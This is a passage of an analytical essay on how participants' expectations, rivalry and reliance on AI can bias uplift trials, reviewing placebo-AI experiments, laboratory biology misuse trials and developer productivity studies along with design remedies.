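| Works harder or persists for longer | Overstated | Probably overstated |
| Leaves the work to the tool | Understated, if the tool falls short | Unclear |
| Accepts wrong answers | Understated | Overstated, if she never notices the errors |
| Overrates her own performance | Unaffected | Overstated |

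When a trial measures completion time, careless participants make the AI look better. Suppose a job takes 80 minutes without AI and 60 with it, including 10 minutes of checking the AI's work. A participant who trusts the tool enough to skip the checks finishes in 50 minutes, so the trial shows a saving of 30 minutes instead of 20. The errors she missed affect the result only if somebody grades the work.

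### A flyer that promised higher intelligence

The best-known evidence that expectation can raise a test score comes from brain training. In *Placebo effects in cognitive training* (2016), Foroughi, Monfort and colleagues used two different flyers to recruit two groups of 25 people. According to Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?*, one flyer advertised "brain training and cognitive enhancement" and claimed that numerous studies had shown that memory training can increase fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The other offered credit points and didn't mention the purpose. Everyone took intelligence tests before and the day after one hour of memory training, which is too little to have a real effect.

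People who had answered the promising flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while the others didn't improve. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so this is a gain of 0.33 to 0.67 standard deviations, or 7 to 13 points on the 100-point test in the earlier examples. An expectancy effect of that size could lift a useless model's result above the hypothetical company's 8-point threshold.

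George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects* says the flyer was the only difference between the groups. But participants chose which flyer to answer, and people attracted by cognitive enhancement may differ from people who want credit points. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, point out that the group attracted by cognitive enhancement was more inclined to believe that intelligence can change. The flyer may therefore have attracted people who were already optimistic, rather than making them optimistic.

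Liu and colleagues report that neither group improved when researchers repeated the experiment with groups that held similar beliefs about intelligence. They then used a poster promising higher fluid intelligence to recruit 50 students in Nanjing, and compared the 25 who thought intelligence can grow with the 25 who thought it can't. Neither group's reasoning scores rose significantly. Because all 50 had read the promise, this result also counts against a large effect of the poster, although the training tasks differed from the original ones and no group was recruited without the promise.

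These experiments are all too small to be conclusive. With 25 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for a difference in final scores extends about 0.55 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Jacky Au, who wrote a 2014 meta-analysis of such training, told HuffPost that a placebo effect "almost certainly" exists but that nobody knows whether it explains all the improvement. Foroughi said the findings do not invalidate earlier work.

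A promise of benefits could raise scores by making participants try harder. In *Cognitive Flexibility Training*, a trial with healthy older adults, the researchers told volunteers in a booklet that they hoped to find benefits. They later suggested that this may have led people to try harder on the final tests, and noted that most participants had assumed they were in the experimental group. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is a guess about motives.

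### AI that was not there

Researchers can use a sham AI to study the effect of belief alone. The tool's effect T is then zero, so any difference between working with and without the supposed AI equals e1 − e0.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, recruited 369 people online to unscramble 20 words. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty according to each person's errors, a second group that an AI would adjust it by reading stress from a webcam image, and a control group that nothing would adapt. Everyone got the same puzzles. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions or solved almost nothing, which left 255. In a second experiment, with 75 people after similar exclusions, each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it.

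In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested 66 people in a laboratory. A letter flashed on the screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to say which of two letters it was. They wore electrodes and believed that an AI was using their stress levels to adapt the task in half of the 400 trials. The researchers told some participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and told the others that it was unreliable and had made performance worse.

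In the newest of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. Each student did this once with no claims about AI, once after hearing that AI would smooth and speed up the cursor, and once after hearing that AI would adjust the cursor using a sensor under the other hand. The researchers staged a connection error to make the software seem real.

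| Experiment | Expected beforehand | Judged afterwards | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | Better with the error-based AI; no clear difference with the webcam AI | Same pattern | 71.1% correct (error-based), 67.6% (webcam), 70.6% (no AI) |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 24.4 puzzles solved with AI, 21.1 without | Better with AI | 61.2% correct with AI, 60.8% without |
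| Kloft and colleagues | Faster with AI (62 on a scale where 50 means no difference) | Slightly faster with AI (55) | 604 ms and 90.1% correct with AI, 611 ms and 89.4% without |
| von Felten and colleagues | 5.6 out of 7 with either AI, 3.6 without | No clear difference in workload or usability | 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second with AI, 5.54 without |

The claims raised expectations much more than they raised performance. Only Kloft and colleagues found a measurable gain, and it was tiny. Participants responded about 1 percent faster and were right 0.7 percentage points more often, which is roughly 0.08 standard deviations, or less than 2 points on the 100-point test. Practice made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first, about three times the speedup from the sham AI.

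That small gain is hard to explain. Participants who had read that the AI was harmful also responded faster with it, so they were probably not trying to confirm what the researchers had told them. But the gain was no smaller among the 10 people, out of 64 in the final sample, who said afterwards that they hadn't believed in the AI. Another 27 said they had been partly suspicious. They all answered after the researchers had revealed the deception, so some may have claimed a suspicion they never had. Alternatively, an on-screen message saying that a system was active might have made people pay more attention, whatever they thought of the AI.

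Kosch and colleagues found no average gain, but people who expected more from the AI did somewhat better with it. In the second experiment, the difference in people's expectations between the two conditions correlated with the difference in their scores (r = 0.28). The researchers read this as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance. But they had not randomly assigned how strongly each person believed in the AI, and people may have had other reasons to try harder in one condition.

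In the second experiment, the 95 percent interval for the sham AI's effect runs from roughly 5 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The upper end is about 0.3 standard deviations, just below the smallest gain that Foroughi and colleagues reported. So expectation probably has a smaller effect on short puzzles than the brain-training result suggests, but the effect could still be large enough to matter to a company with a fixed threshold.

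These tasks also left little room for persistence. Each puzzle in Kosch's experiments ended after 45 seconds, and Kloft's participants had a second and a half to answer. A novice who keeps growing cells for another week because she trusts her chatbot could gain much more from persisting. The sham AI supposedly worked in the background without giving answers, so participants couldn't leave the work to it or accept its mistakes, and only experiments with a working system can show whether they would.

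### The same chatbot, differently described

If two groups use the same model but hold different beliefs about it, a difference in their average scores reflects their beliefs.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran a comparison of this kind with 162 American workers from Prolific. Each used one of six older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a web page introducing their model. A third read an accurate introduction, a third read that it was a better model, and the rest read that it was a weaker one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might have read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the chatbot to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms. The best submission for each task earned $10.

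Before using the chatbot, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among people who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed as they worked but didn't disappear. The change in people's impressions was predicted by whether the chatbot had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it, but not by how well they did on the tasks.

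The description also seemed to change how people worked, mainly on the acronym task. Those with high expectations sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and paused less between them. Their final acronyms were about twice as similar to the chatbot's own wording (0.32, compared with 0.17). Part of these differences may come from the models, since people with high expectations had weaker models on average because the best models could not be oversold and the worst could not be undersold.

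Morabito and colleagues conclude that the quality of the work depended only on the model's true capability, but their data don't rule out an effect of expectations. After adjusting for the actual model, quality rose by 0.14 standard deviations with each step toward a more flattering description. The most and least flattering descriptions were two steps apart, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (95 percent interval about −0.2 to 0.8), or nearly 6 points on the 100-point test. This difference could easily be chance. The grading adds uncertainty because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30), about as weakly as the human raters' scores correlated with each other.

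The experiment is still closer to an uplift trial than any of the sham studies is. Morabito and colleagues suggest that quality may not depend on trust when people work with a chatbot over many turns, because the model produces the text however they prompt it. That reasoning is less convincing for laboratory work, where the chatbot can write a protocol but the participant has to carry it out.

### Telling employees that AI is a partner

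Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tried to change what people think AI is for. All 388 participants worked for the retailer Gap Inc. and had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. In the first task, pairs wrote a plan for using AI in their part of the company. Control pairs worked however they liked, while treated pairs had to meet online, discuss the plan aloud and ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. Next, control participants had a lesson on Copilot's features, and treated participants had training that presented AI as a "thought partner". Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about AI.

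After the thought-partner training, documents averaged 18.1 out of 20, compared with 17.3 in the control arm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Treated participants' documents got a perfect score more often (77 versus 62 percent), but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing that most documents had reached the maximum. Only 87 of the 194 treated employees submitted a document, compared with 123 of the 194 controls, so as a share of everyone assigned, perfect documents were slightly rarer in the treated arm (35 versus 39 percent).

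It isn't clear that the training changed beliefs either. Agreement that AI is a thought partner rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale in the treated arm and by 0.08 in the control arm, a difference that could be due to chance. Interest in exploring AI rose more among treated participants. But the researchers first measured these beliefs after the pair task, when treated participants were less positive than controls, so the treated participants may only have been recovering from a frustrating task. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how belief affects performance.

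The pair task is more relevant to uplift trials. Treated pairs scored 10.7 out of 22 and control pairs 15.6, a difference of 0.81 standard deviations. Many treated pairs could not hold their meeting, and 27 percent produced no document, compared with 4 percent of control pairs. The AI grader's preference for longer documents explains about a third of the difference in scores, and the treated arm worked in the afternoon while the control arm worked in the morning. Even so, the result suggests that researchers can greatly reduce the measured uplift by imposing a way of using AI, without changing anyone's trust in it.

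### Leaving the work to the tool

A participant can lose points by trusting AI even if all of its output is correct. Suppose an AI draft scores 60 points unrevised and 70 after an hour of revision, while people without AI average 50. If participants skip the revision because they assume the draft is finished, the trial will measure an uplift of 10 points instead of 20.

Students have described both this reaction and its opposite. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), an interview study on introductory programming, some students said AI was just a faster way to get results they already wanted. Five said it relieved the frustration of being stuck, which might keep someone working who would otherwise give up. The interviews can't show which reaction is more common in a trial that pays a bonus for success.

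Researchers can also accidentally remove evidence of carelessness. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of tasks that take less than five minutes, the researchers read the responses and excluded those that were wrong or showed little effort. This makes sense when measuring how long people take to do a task properly. It would be a mistake in an uplift trial, because if confidence in AI makes people careless, the careless responses are part of the effect. The researchers also observed that people used AI in very different ways. Some may have used it only to check their own answers, or asked it a question out of curiosity and ignored the reply.

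### Accepting wrong answers

Whether trust lowers a score depends on how good the AI is compared with the person using it. Suppose the AI is right with probability r and the participant alone is right with probability s. If she accepts its advice with probability c and can't tell good advice from bad, her chance of a correct answer is

cr + (1 − c)s

If a participant's acceptance of the AI's answers rises by Δc, her score changes by Δc(r − s), so more trust raises her score if she knows less than the AI and lowers it if she knows more.

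Relying more on an AI can lower participants' scores if they have been led to overestimate its accuracy. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes a study in which Rastogi and colleagues told participants that an AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the main task, the advice participants saw was right only 58.3 percent of the time. For a person who would be right 70 percent of the time alone, accepting the advice 20 percentage points more often would raise her score by 3 points if the AI were 85 percent accurate, but would lower it by 2.3 points at its actual accuracy.

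Collins objects that the participants were justified in relying on the AI, given what the researchers had told and shown them. The same objection applies to an uplift trial whose researchers oversell the tool. If participants then follow bad advice, the trial has measured the effect of the researchers' claims as well as the effect of the model.

There is little direct evidence on whether changing people's trust changes how often they accept wrong output. Morabito and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and colleagues that people's trust in an AI depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. They argue that when people can only accept or reject advice, a change in trust almost automatically changes performance. However, von Felten and colleagues report that when Leffrang and Mueller labeled an ordinary statistical model "AI", the label changed how people saw the model but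 not how much they followed its advice. The copying in Morabito's acronym task suggests that high expectations make people edit less, but the acronyms were jokes, with no wrong answers, so the task doesn't show whether people also accept more wrong output.

An uplift researcher needs to know how often people accept right and wrong answers under both high and low expectations. A warning that makes participants reject more answers, both right and wrong, would reduce over-reliance but could still lower their scores. Changing how people check answers might work better than changing how much they trust them. In an experiment that Collins discusses, Buçinca and colleagues concluded that design features that force people to think can reduce over-reliance. The experiment used a simulated AI, and Collins doubts that people respond to a simulated AI as they would to a real one.

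In a long protocol, small differences in how carefully participants check the AI's instructions add up. Suppose a protocol has ten steps, and at each step the AI has a 5 percent chance of giving an instruction that would ruin the experiment. A participant who catches half of these mistakes and does everything else correctly succeeds 78 percent of the time (0.975^10). One who catches none succeeds 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). If half the control arm succeeds, the measured uplift is 28 percentage points when participants catch half the mistakes and 10 when they catch none.

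### Beliefs people bring and beliefs the trial adds

The pragmatic case for keeping these effects in the result holds only if ordinary users share the participants' beliefs.

Many people expect a lot from AI before any researcher tries to persuade them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that AI would cut the time for a simple task by 58 percent, from 97 seconds to 41. They expected help from another person to save only about 11 seconds. They also overestimated how much time and effort AI saves. Kloft and colleagues found that such optimism is hard to remove. In an online follow-up, 90 people read that the AI had made earlier users perform worse. Those who had to answer questions about this text correctly before continuing were less optimistic than the others, but they still expected to be faster with the AI.

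A trial can still strengthen these beliefs. In Morabito's experiment, a single web page raised ratings of the same chatbots, and a short description added about two points out of seven to what people expected from an ordinary mouse. Researchers can also recruit people who are already enthusiastic, as Foroughi may have done with a flyer. In both cases, some of the measured reaction would come from the trial rather than from ordinary use.

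Researchers could separate the effects of recruitment and the trial itself by asking the same question about expected performance of ordinary users who have never heard of the study, applicants who have not yet been introduced to it, and participants in the AI arm after their introduction. A difference between ordinary users and applicants would suggest that recruitment attracted people with different expectations, and a rise during the introduction would show how much the trial had raised them.

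Beliefs may differ without affecting scores, so the researchers would also need an experiment. They could randomly give some people in the AI arm the usual introduction and others a plain one, such as a link and a login, that resembles how people normally first encounter the tool. Everyone would use the same model. The difference in graded scores between the two groups would estimate how much the usual introduction had distorted e1. The researchers would need about 392 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

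An introduction to the AI may teach skills as well as raise hopes, and researchers would have to separate the two effects. Fuhr and Werle (2018), in *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, randomly assigned 103 people to hear either a 20-minute mental training or a philosophy lecture, and within each group varied what they told people about the recording. Uplift researchers could similarly vary whether participants get a lesson in using the AI and, separately, whether they hear that it is powerful. If only the lesson raised scores, the gain would come from skill, and it would belong in the estimate if real users can be expected to learn the same things.

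Researchers studying misuse can't survey the eventual users, but they could introduce the same model enthusiastically to some participants and skeptically to others, and report the uplift for each group. If the two results fell on opposite sides of a company's threshold, the company's decision would depend on an assumption about how much attackers trust AI.

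## What published uplift trials reveal about these effects

Hong and colleagues note that early public studies of AI and biological misuse with human participants, including those that OpenAI and RAND published in 2024, mostly tested planning on paper and finding information. A participant can usually improve a written plan by spending longer on it, so effort may have affected those results more than it affects laboratory work. The few earlier laboratory studies were short or had no more than ten participants. With five people in each arm, one control participant who gives up on a task she could have completed lowers her arm's success rate by 20 percentage points.

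Three later trials give enough detail to estimate how many participants would have had to react to the trial, and how strongly, to produce or hide each trial's result.

### A laboratory trial that found almost no difference

The main outcome in Hong and colleagues' trial was completing all three core laboratory tasks. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the control arm (6.6 percent). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

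Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it, an uplift of 15 percentage points. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial. That would have been a mistake if participants' reactions had hidden an uplift as large as the forecast.

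Rearranging D = T + e1 − e0 shows how large those reactions would have had to be:

e1 − e0 = D − T = −1.4 − 15 = −16.4

Rivalry in the control arm could account for only part of the 16.4 points. Even if all five successful controls succeeded only because they wanted to beat the AI arm, e0 would be 6.6 points. The other 9.8 points would require about eight people in the AI arm who could have completed all three tasks to have failed because they trusted the models too much. Without any rivalry, that number would be about 13.

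Reactions on that scale are unlikely. The medical trials with blinded assessors could not rule out a bias of about 0.2 standard deviations, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent to about 9.2 percent, or two more people in an arm of this size. Chance could have hidden a larger effect, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 percent probability of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the true difference were at the top of the interval, reactions would have had to hide only another 8 percentage points to conceal the forecast uplift.

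Some results suggest that participants accepted wrong answers. The models often gave incorrect information on the DNA assembly task. The AI arm submitted its first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates, and the AI arm's success rate was 2.8 percentage points lower. This looks like over-reliance, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer. If so, a skeptical novice would have done no better, and the errors would be part of the tool's effect on novices (T) rather than a result of their trust in it (e1).

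### The tasks on which the AI arm did better

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of controls. The difference, about 0.32 standard deviations, narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059).

If the models gave no real help and the whole difference came from discouraged controls, about 10 of the 34 controls who failed would have succeeded had they been as motivated as the AI arm. This is conceivable, since a bias of 0.2 standard deviations would account for about 9 of the 13.6 points, and chance could account for the rest.

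Attendance doesn't suggest that the controls gave up. In each arm, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, while 12 people in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm fell short. Among those who attended regularly, the difference in success was larger (79.7 versus 62.5 percent). If demoralization explains this difference, the controls must have kept attending for eight weeks but worked less while they were there. Their hourly wage gave them a reason to do that. The bonus may not have given them much reason to try harder, because Hong and colleagues describe it as a payment for completing the protocol, which could mean staying until the end.

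Participants also rated their effort on a standard workload questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 in both arms in the first week. In the last week it was 5.4 in the control arm and 5.1 in the AI arm. That difference could easily be chance, and it doesn't suggest that controls were trying less. The median number of attempts needed to grow cells successfully was four in the control arm and three in the AI arm, so extra attempts don't explain the AI arm's advantage either. However, participants rated only the tasks they said they were working on, so the ratings would not include tasks they had quietly abandoned.

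In weeks 2 and 8, the researchers asked participants about their beliefs. Between the two surveys, controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping. This gave controls more reason for resentment, but their average frustration fell from 5.1 to 4.5. In the AI arm, any boost from high expectations probably faded over time.

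Hong and colleagues also report that more people in the AI arm than in the other arm completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This result is more vulnerable to participants' reactions, because the first step of each task was the participant's own report of having started it. Starting depends more on willingness than skill, and an early lead can carry through to later steps. If 70 people in one arm and 60 in the other start a task, and half of those remaining pass each later step, the first arm will be ahead at every step (35 to 30, then about 17 to 15) even if AI helps with none of them. However, a chatbot's explanation of an unfamiliar task may be what enables a novice to start, in which case the extra starts are real uplift.

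Covert AI use by the control group probably had little effect on the results. Four of the 69 control participants who answered a question about it admitted using AI during the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Another seven didn't answer. Even if all 11 had used AI throughout and benefited as much as the AI arm, correcting for this would raise the difference between the arms in growing cells only from 13.6 to 15.9 points.

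### Novices who scored higher than experts

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger uplift on computer-based biology problems. After statistical adjustment, novices answered about 5 percent correctly without AI and more than 17 percent with it. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the accuracy rates differ by a factor of about 3.5. The uplift is about 0.79 standard deviations (interval 0.53 to 1.06).

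They don't estimate the size or direction of the subject-expectancy bias they acknowledge. Several features of the design could have encouraged it. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice problems over two months, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Because the order was fixed, random assignment didn't protect this comparison, and participants could tell which condition came next and save their energy for the problems on which they could use AI. The other 47 participants, who could program, typically did one coding task each in a single condition. Some participants had evaluated language models before, and some were red-teamers, who test models for dangerous behavior, so they may have had views about what the study ought to find.

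Most of the participants who did the written problems were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this pay arrangement gave participants little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to keep working on a hard problem when they couldn't use AI. Paying no bonus may therefore reduce covert AI use but make demoralization more likely.

Readers can't tell from the control group's scores which participants had stopped trying. Many of the problems asked participants to identify every correct statement in a list. Random guessing gets all four statements in a list right one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time, and the chance is much lower for longer lists. A control score of 5 percent could therefore come from a novice who worked for hours and learned nothing useful, or from one who guessed and stopped early. Scores without AI also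 barely rose as participants spent longer on a problem, which fits both explanations.

Experts answered some of the same questions with internet access but no AI, and their scores give a better idea of how much demoralization could explain.

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

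If discouragement explained the whole difference between novices with and without AI, those without it would have outscored the experts had they made a proper effort. That is hard to believe, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and a determined novice with more time might come closer to them than the table suggests. The argument doesn't work for every test. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3 percent and experts 32.5 percent, so the novices' score was one that people can reach without AI.

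The models' own scores are consistent with this. On the pathogen test, models working alone averaged 41.1 percent, almost the same as novices who had their help. A novice could have reached that score by copying the models' answers, whatever she hoped or feared about the study. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2 percent, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Since the AI was right more often than its users would have been alone, over-reliance is unlikely to have lowered these results much. Too little trust may have lowered them, since 83 percent of the people with AI tried to verify its output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

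AI gave no uplift on a long virology problem, where participants with AI averaged 53.4 percent and those without it averaged 58.2. The researchers had given the most relevant scientific paper to every participant but not to the models, and they think this removed much of the AI's advantage. On a coding task, people with AI scored 77.8 percent and people without it scored 16.7. Participants' general enthusiasm or resentment would presumably affect both tasks, so it doesn't easily explain why the uplift was large on one and absent on the other. The comparison is imperfect because different people did different tasks and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology problem.

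Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence as they worked, and those with AI were more confident throughout. Both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were completely certain, their scores averaged about 45 percent with AI and 35 percent without it. These ratings don't measure what participants expected from AI beforehand, because those with AI had already seen its answers.

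Reactions as large as those found elsewhere would not remove the overall uplift. If belief raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations with AI and lowered them by 0.2 without it, 0.39 of the 0.79 standard deviation uplift would remain. But most of the written answers came from the same ten people, so a few participants who made less effort without AI could have made the uplift look considerably larger.

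### Developers who thought they were faster

Becker and colleagues measured developers' expectations before assignment and again after the developers had finished. The numbers below apply the developers' average answers and the measured effect to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before assignment | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
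| Measured | 119 |

The developers had spent months working under both conditions and still believed AI had saved them about as much time as they had forecast. If the researchers had relied on that estimate, they would have reported a saving instead of a slowdown.

The developers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and AI didn't slow them down on the jobs for which they predicted the largest savings. They had a fair idea of where AI would help most, but they were wrong about how much it helped overall. One possible reason is that easier work feels faster. Some developers said that using AI took less effort, and 69 percent kept using the code editor Cursor after the study. In recordings, the developers were also idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when they could use AI.

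Developers' estimates also differ from activity records in ordinary workplaces. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work, while activity logs showed that the time spent reviewing their code was rising steeply. The logs have no randomized control group, so AI may not have caused the rise.

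A wish to please the researchers is very unlikely to have caused the slowdown, and there is no sign that developers hid a larger slowdown by rounding down their hours. For jobs with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24 percent based on the hours developers reported and 25 percent based on the length of the recordings.

Rivalry, in which developers work unusually fast when they can't use AI, is also a poor explanation. Suppose AI really reduced the time for a job by 20 percent. A job that took 119 minutes with AI would then normally take 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8). To match the trial's result, developers would have had to finish it in 100 minutes, cutting a third of their normal time by effort alone, while still satisfying reviewers on projects with very high standards.

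### Whether the experiment caused the slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and judged that five probably contributed. One was over-optimism about AI, which can lead developers to use it on tasks they would finish sooner without it. This expectancy effect makes the tool look worse. Because other developers share the optimism, a pragmatic researcher would leave its effect in the estimate.

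Overuse caused by the experiment is different, because it would not occur in ordinary work. Several developers reported such overuse, although the researchers had told them to use AI only to the extent they thought it made them productive. In their discussion, Becker and colleagues report no clear effect on the slowdown, but their chart caption describes a greater slowdown among developers who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible. With only 16 developers, the comparison can't show whether overuse added to the slowdown. If it did, the trial understated AI's usefulness to developers who use it as they please.

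Ten of the 21 explanations were possible artifacts of the experiment. The researchers judged five of these unlikely and left five open, including overuse and task order. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for the hours when they were most alert. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't see the developers' whole working day.

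They found better evidence against selective dropout. Developers failed to finish seven jobs without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything still showed a 21 percent slowdown. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 jobs, most often because the jobs proved too hard. When asked, they said the ban on AI had not influenced these decisions.

The recordings also let the researchers check compliance without relying on developers' honesty. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 labeled recordings of jobs that didn't allow it, at least once by accident. They used no AI in about 16 percent of the recordings of jobs that allowed it. The researchers removed one developer entirely for widespread cheating. If the recorded jobs were typical, AI use differed between the conditions by about 78 percentage points, and actually using AI would have slowed developers by closer to 24 percent (19 ÷ 0.78)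 than 19.

### Developers who will not work without AI

After METR's first trial, one developer told the researchers that they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work. By the second trial, this reluctance had become common enough to threaten the result.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the other six, so her total falls from 1,000 minutes to 800, a saving of 20 percent. She might keep some of those four jobs out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI.

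| Jobs she withholds | Time without AI | Time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |
| Two | 800 | 700 | 12.5% |
| All four | 600 | 600 | 0% |

The trial would show no saving, although AI saves her more than three hours. A similar error occurs if the developers who benefit most decline to take part. Developers who resent working without AI and slow down on those jobs would push the estimate the other way, but researchers can't tell the size of either error from the recorded times, so they can't assume that the errors cancel out.

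According to *Vibe Coding*, METR itself warned of selection effects in the follow-up and described its evidence as "very weak". The follow-up is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether newer tools speed up experienced developers.

Misuse trials may face the same problem. As more people use chatbots every day, those willing to go eight weeks without one may become less typical of novices.

### What researchers report

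Researchers report more about grading and attendance than about what participants believed. Hong and colleagues describe in detail how they kept graders from knowing who had AI, but not what the recruitment and consent materials revealed about the hypothesis. They first surveyed participants' views of AI after assignment. In that early survey, controls rated its usefulness at 4.0 out of 5 and the AI arm rated it at 3.8. The arms held similar views by then, but readers can't tell from the survey whether learning their assignment had already changed anyone's mind.

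METR's essay on the lessons of the laboratory trial acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects. It discusses both participants who are slow to learn to use AI and the tools that developers might later build around the models, but it does not discuss blinding or participants' expectations.

| Safeguard | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
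|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes | Not for the ten who alternated | Yes, job by job |
| Participants blinded | No | No | No |
| Information given about the hypothesis | Not reported in the paper | Not reported in the main text | Recruitment notice and instructions revealed it |
| Scoring protected from bias | Blinded staff tested samples | Data collectors lacked most of the answers | Self-reported hours, partly checked against recordings |
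| Pay | Hourly, with a completion bonus | Hourly for most on written problems, with no performance bonus | $150 an hour |
| Expectations measured before assignment | No, first surveyed afterwards | Not reported in the main text | Yes, for every job |
| Beliefs measured later | Weeks 2 and 8 | Confidence during the work | Estimated saving at the end |
| AI use without permission | 4 of 69 controls admitted it | Logged on the study's platform only | 3 of 54 labeled recordings |
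| Losses in each condition | 13 of 77 with AI, 12 of 76 without, by attendance | Not reported in the main text | 6 unfinished jobs with AI, 7 without |

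## Designs that reduce or measure the effects

Researchers could fill many of the gaps in these trials cheaply with more careful wording and a few survey questions. Other remedies need extra groups and far more participants. No design recovers T exactly from D = T + e1 − e0, but some shrink e1 or e0, and others give evidence of their size.

The longest list of remedies is in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which has 33 guidelines and a catalogue of threats adapted from a standard framework for experiments. The catalogue puts hypothesis guessing under construct validity (whether a trial measures what it claims to measure) and rivalry and demoralization in the control arm under internal validity (whether AI access caused the difference between arms). In practice they overlap, since a control participant who guesses that her arm should do worse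 may try less as a result. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

### Wording, separation and pay

Neutral recruitment and consent wording can reduce demand effects in both arms. Researchers can't hide that a trial involves AI, and *Principles and Guidelines* calls for them to disclose it, along with any logging of participants' interactions. But they don't have to reveal the result they expect. An advertisement could invite people to a study of how beginners learn laboratory methods, and the consent form could say, truthfully, that earlier trials have found gains, losses and no clear difference. To test a draft, researchers could show it to people who won't take part and ask them what result the team hopes for, much as Orne did with his quasi-controls. The test requires a small survey, and neutral wording may attract fewer applicants.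 It also won't stop most participants from guessing the hypothesis or trusting the tool.

Separating the arms mainly affects e0. Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers stagger the arms' schedules or recruit from scattered places. Controls who never meet the AI arm have no visible rival and nobody to borrow a chatbot from, although they still know they lack AI access. Separation takes space or calendar time, and it can create new differences between the arms. If the AI arm always works in the morning, the trial also compares mornings with afternoons, so researchers should rotate time slots and staff between the arms.

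Researchers can also promise controls AI access after the trial. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends offering it for ethical reasons, but a promise made before assignment may also reduce resentment and bring e0 closer to zero. In a programming trial, this would cost a few months of subscriptions. In a misuse trial, researchers would have to offer a public model with its safeguards on, because giving novices an unrestricted one would create the risk under study. The promise could backfire by making AI access seem more desirable. Programmers who know they will get access later may also put off the tasks they want help with.

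When a company introduces a tool in stages and operational limits decide which teams get it first, researchers can compare early and late teams, whose members may not know about any study. This removes most of the demand effect and the Hawthorne effect. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers underuse such rollouts. Employees still know whether they have the tool, and those without it may resent waiting, but such reactions are part of an ordinary rollout. The method costs little if the company cooperates, but it is unsuitable for misuse research, and early teams may differ from late ones in unrecorded ways.

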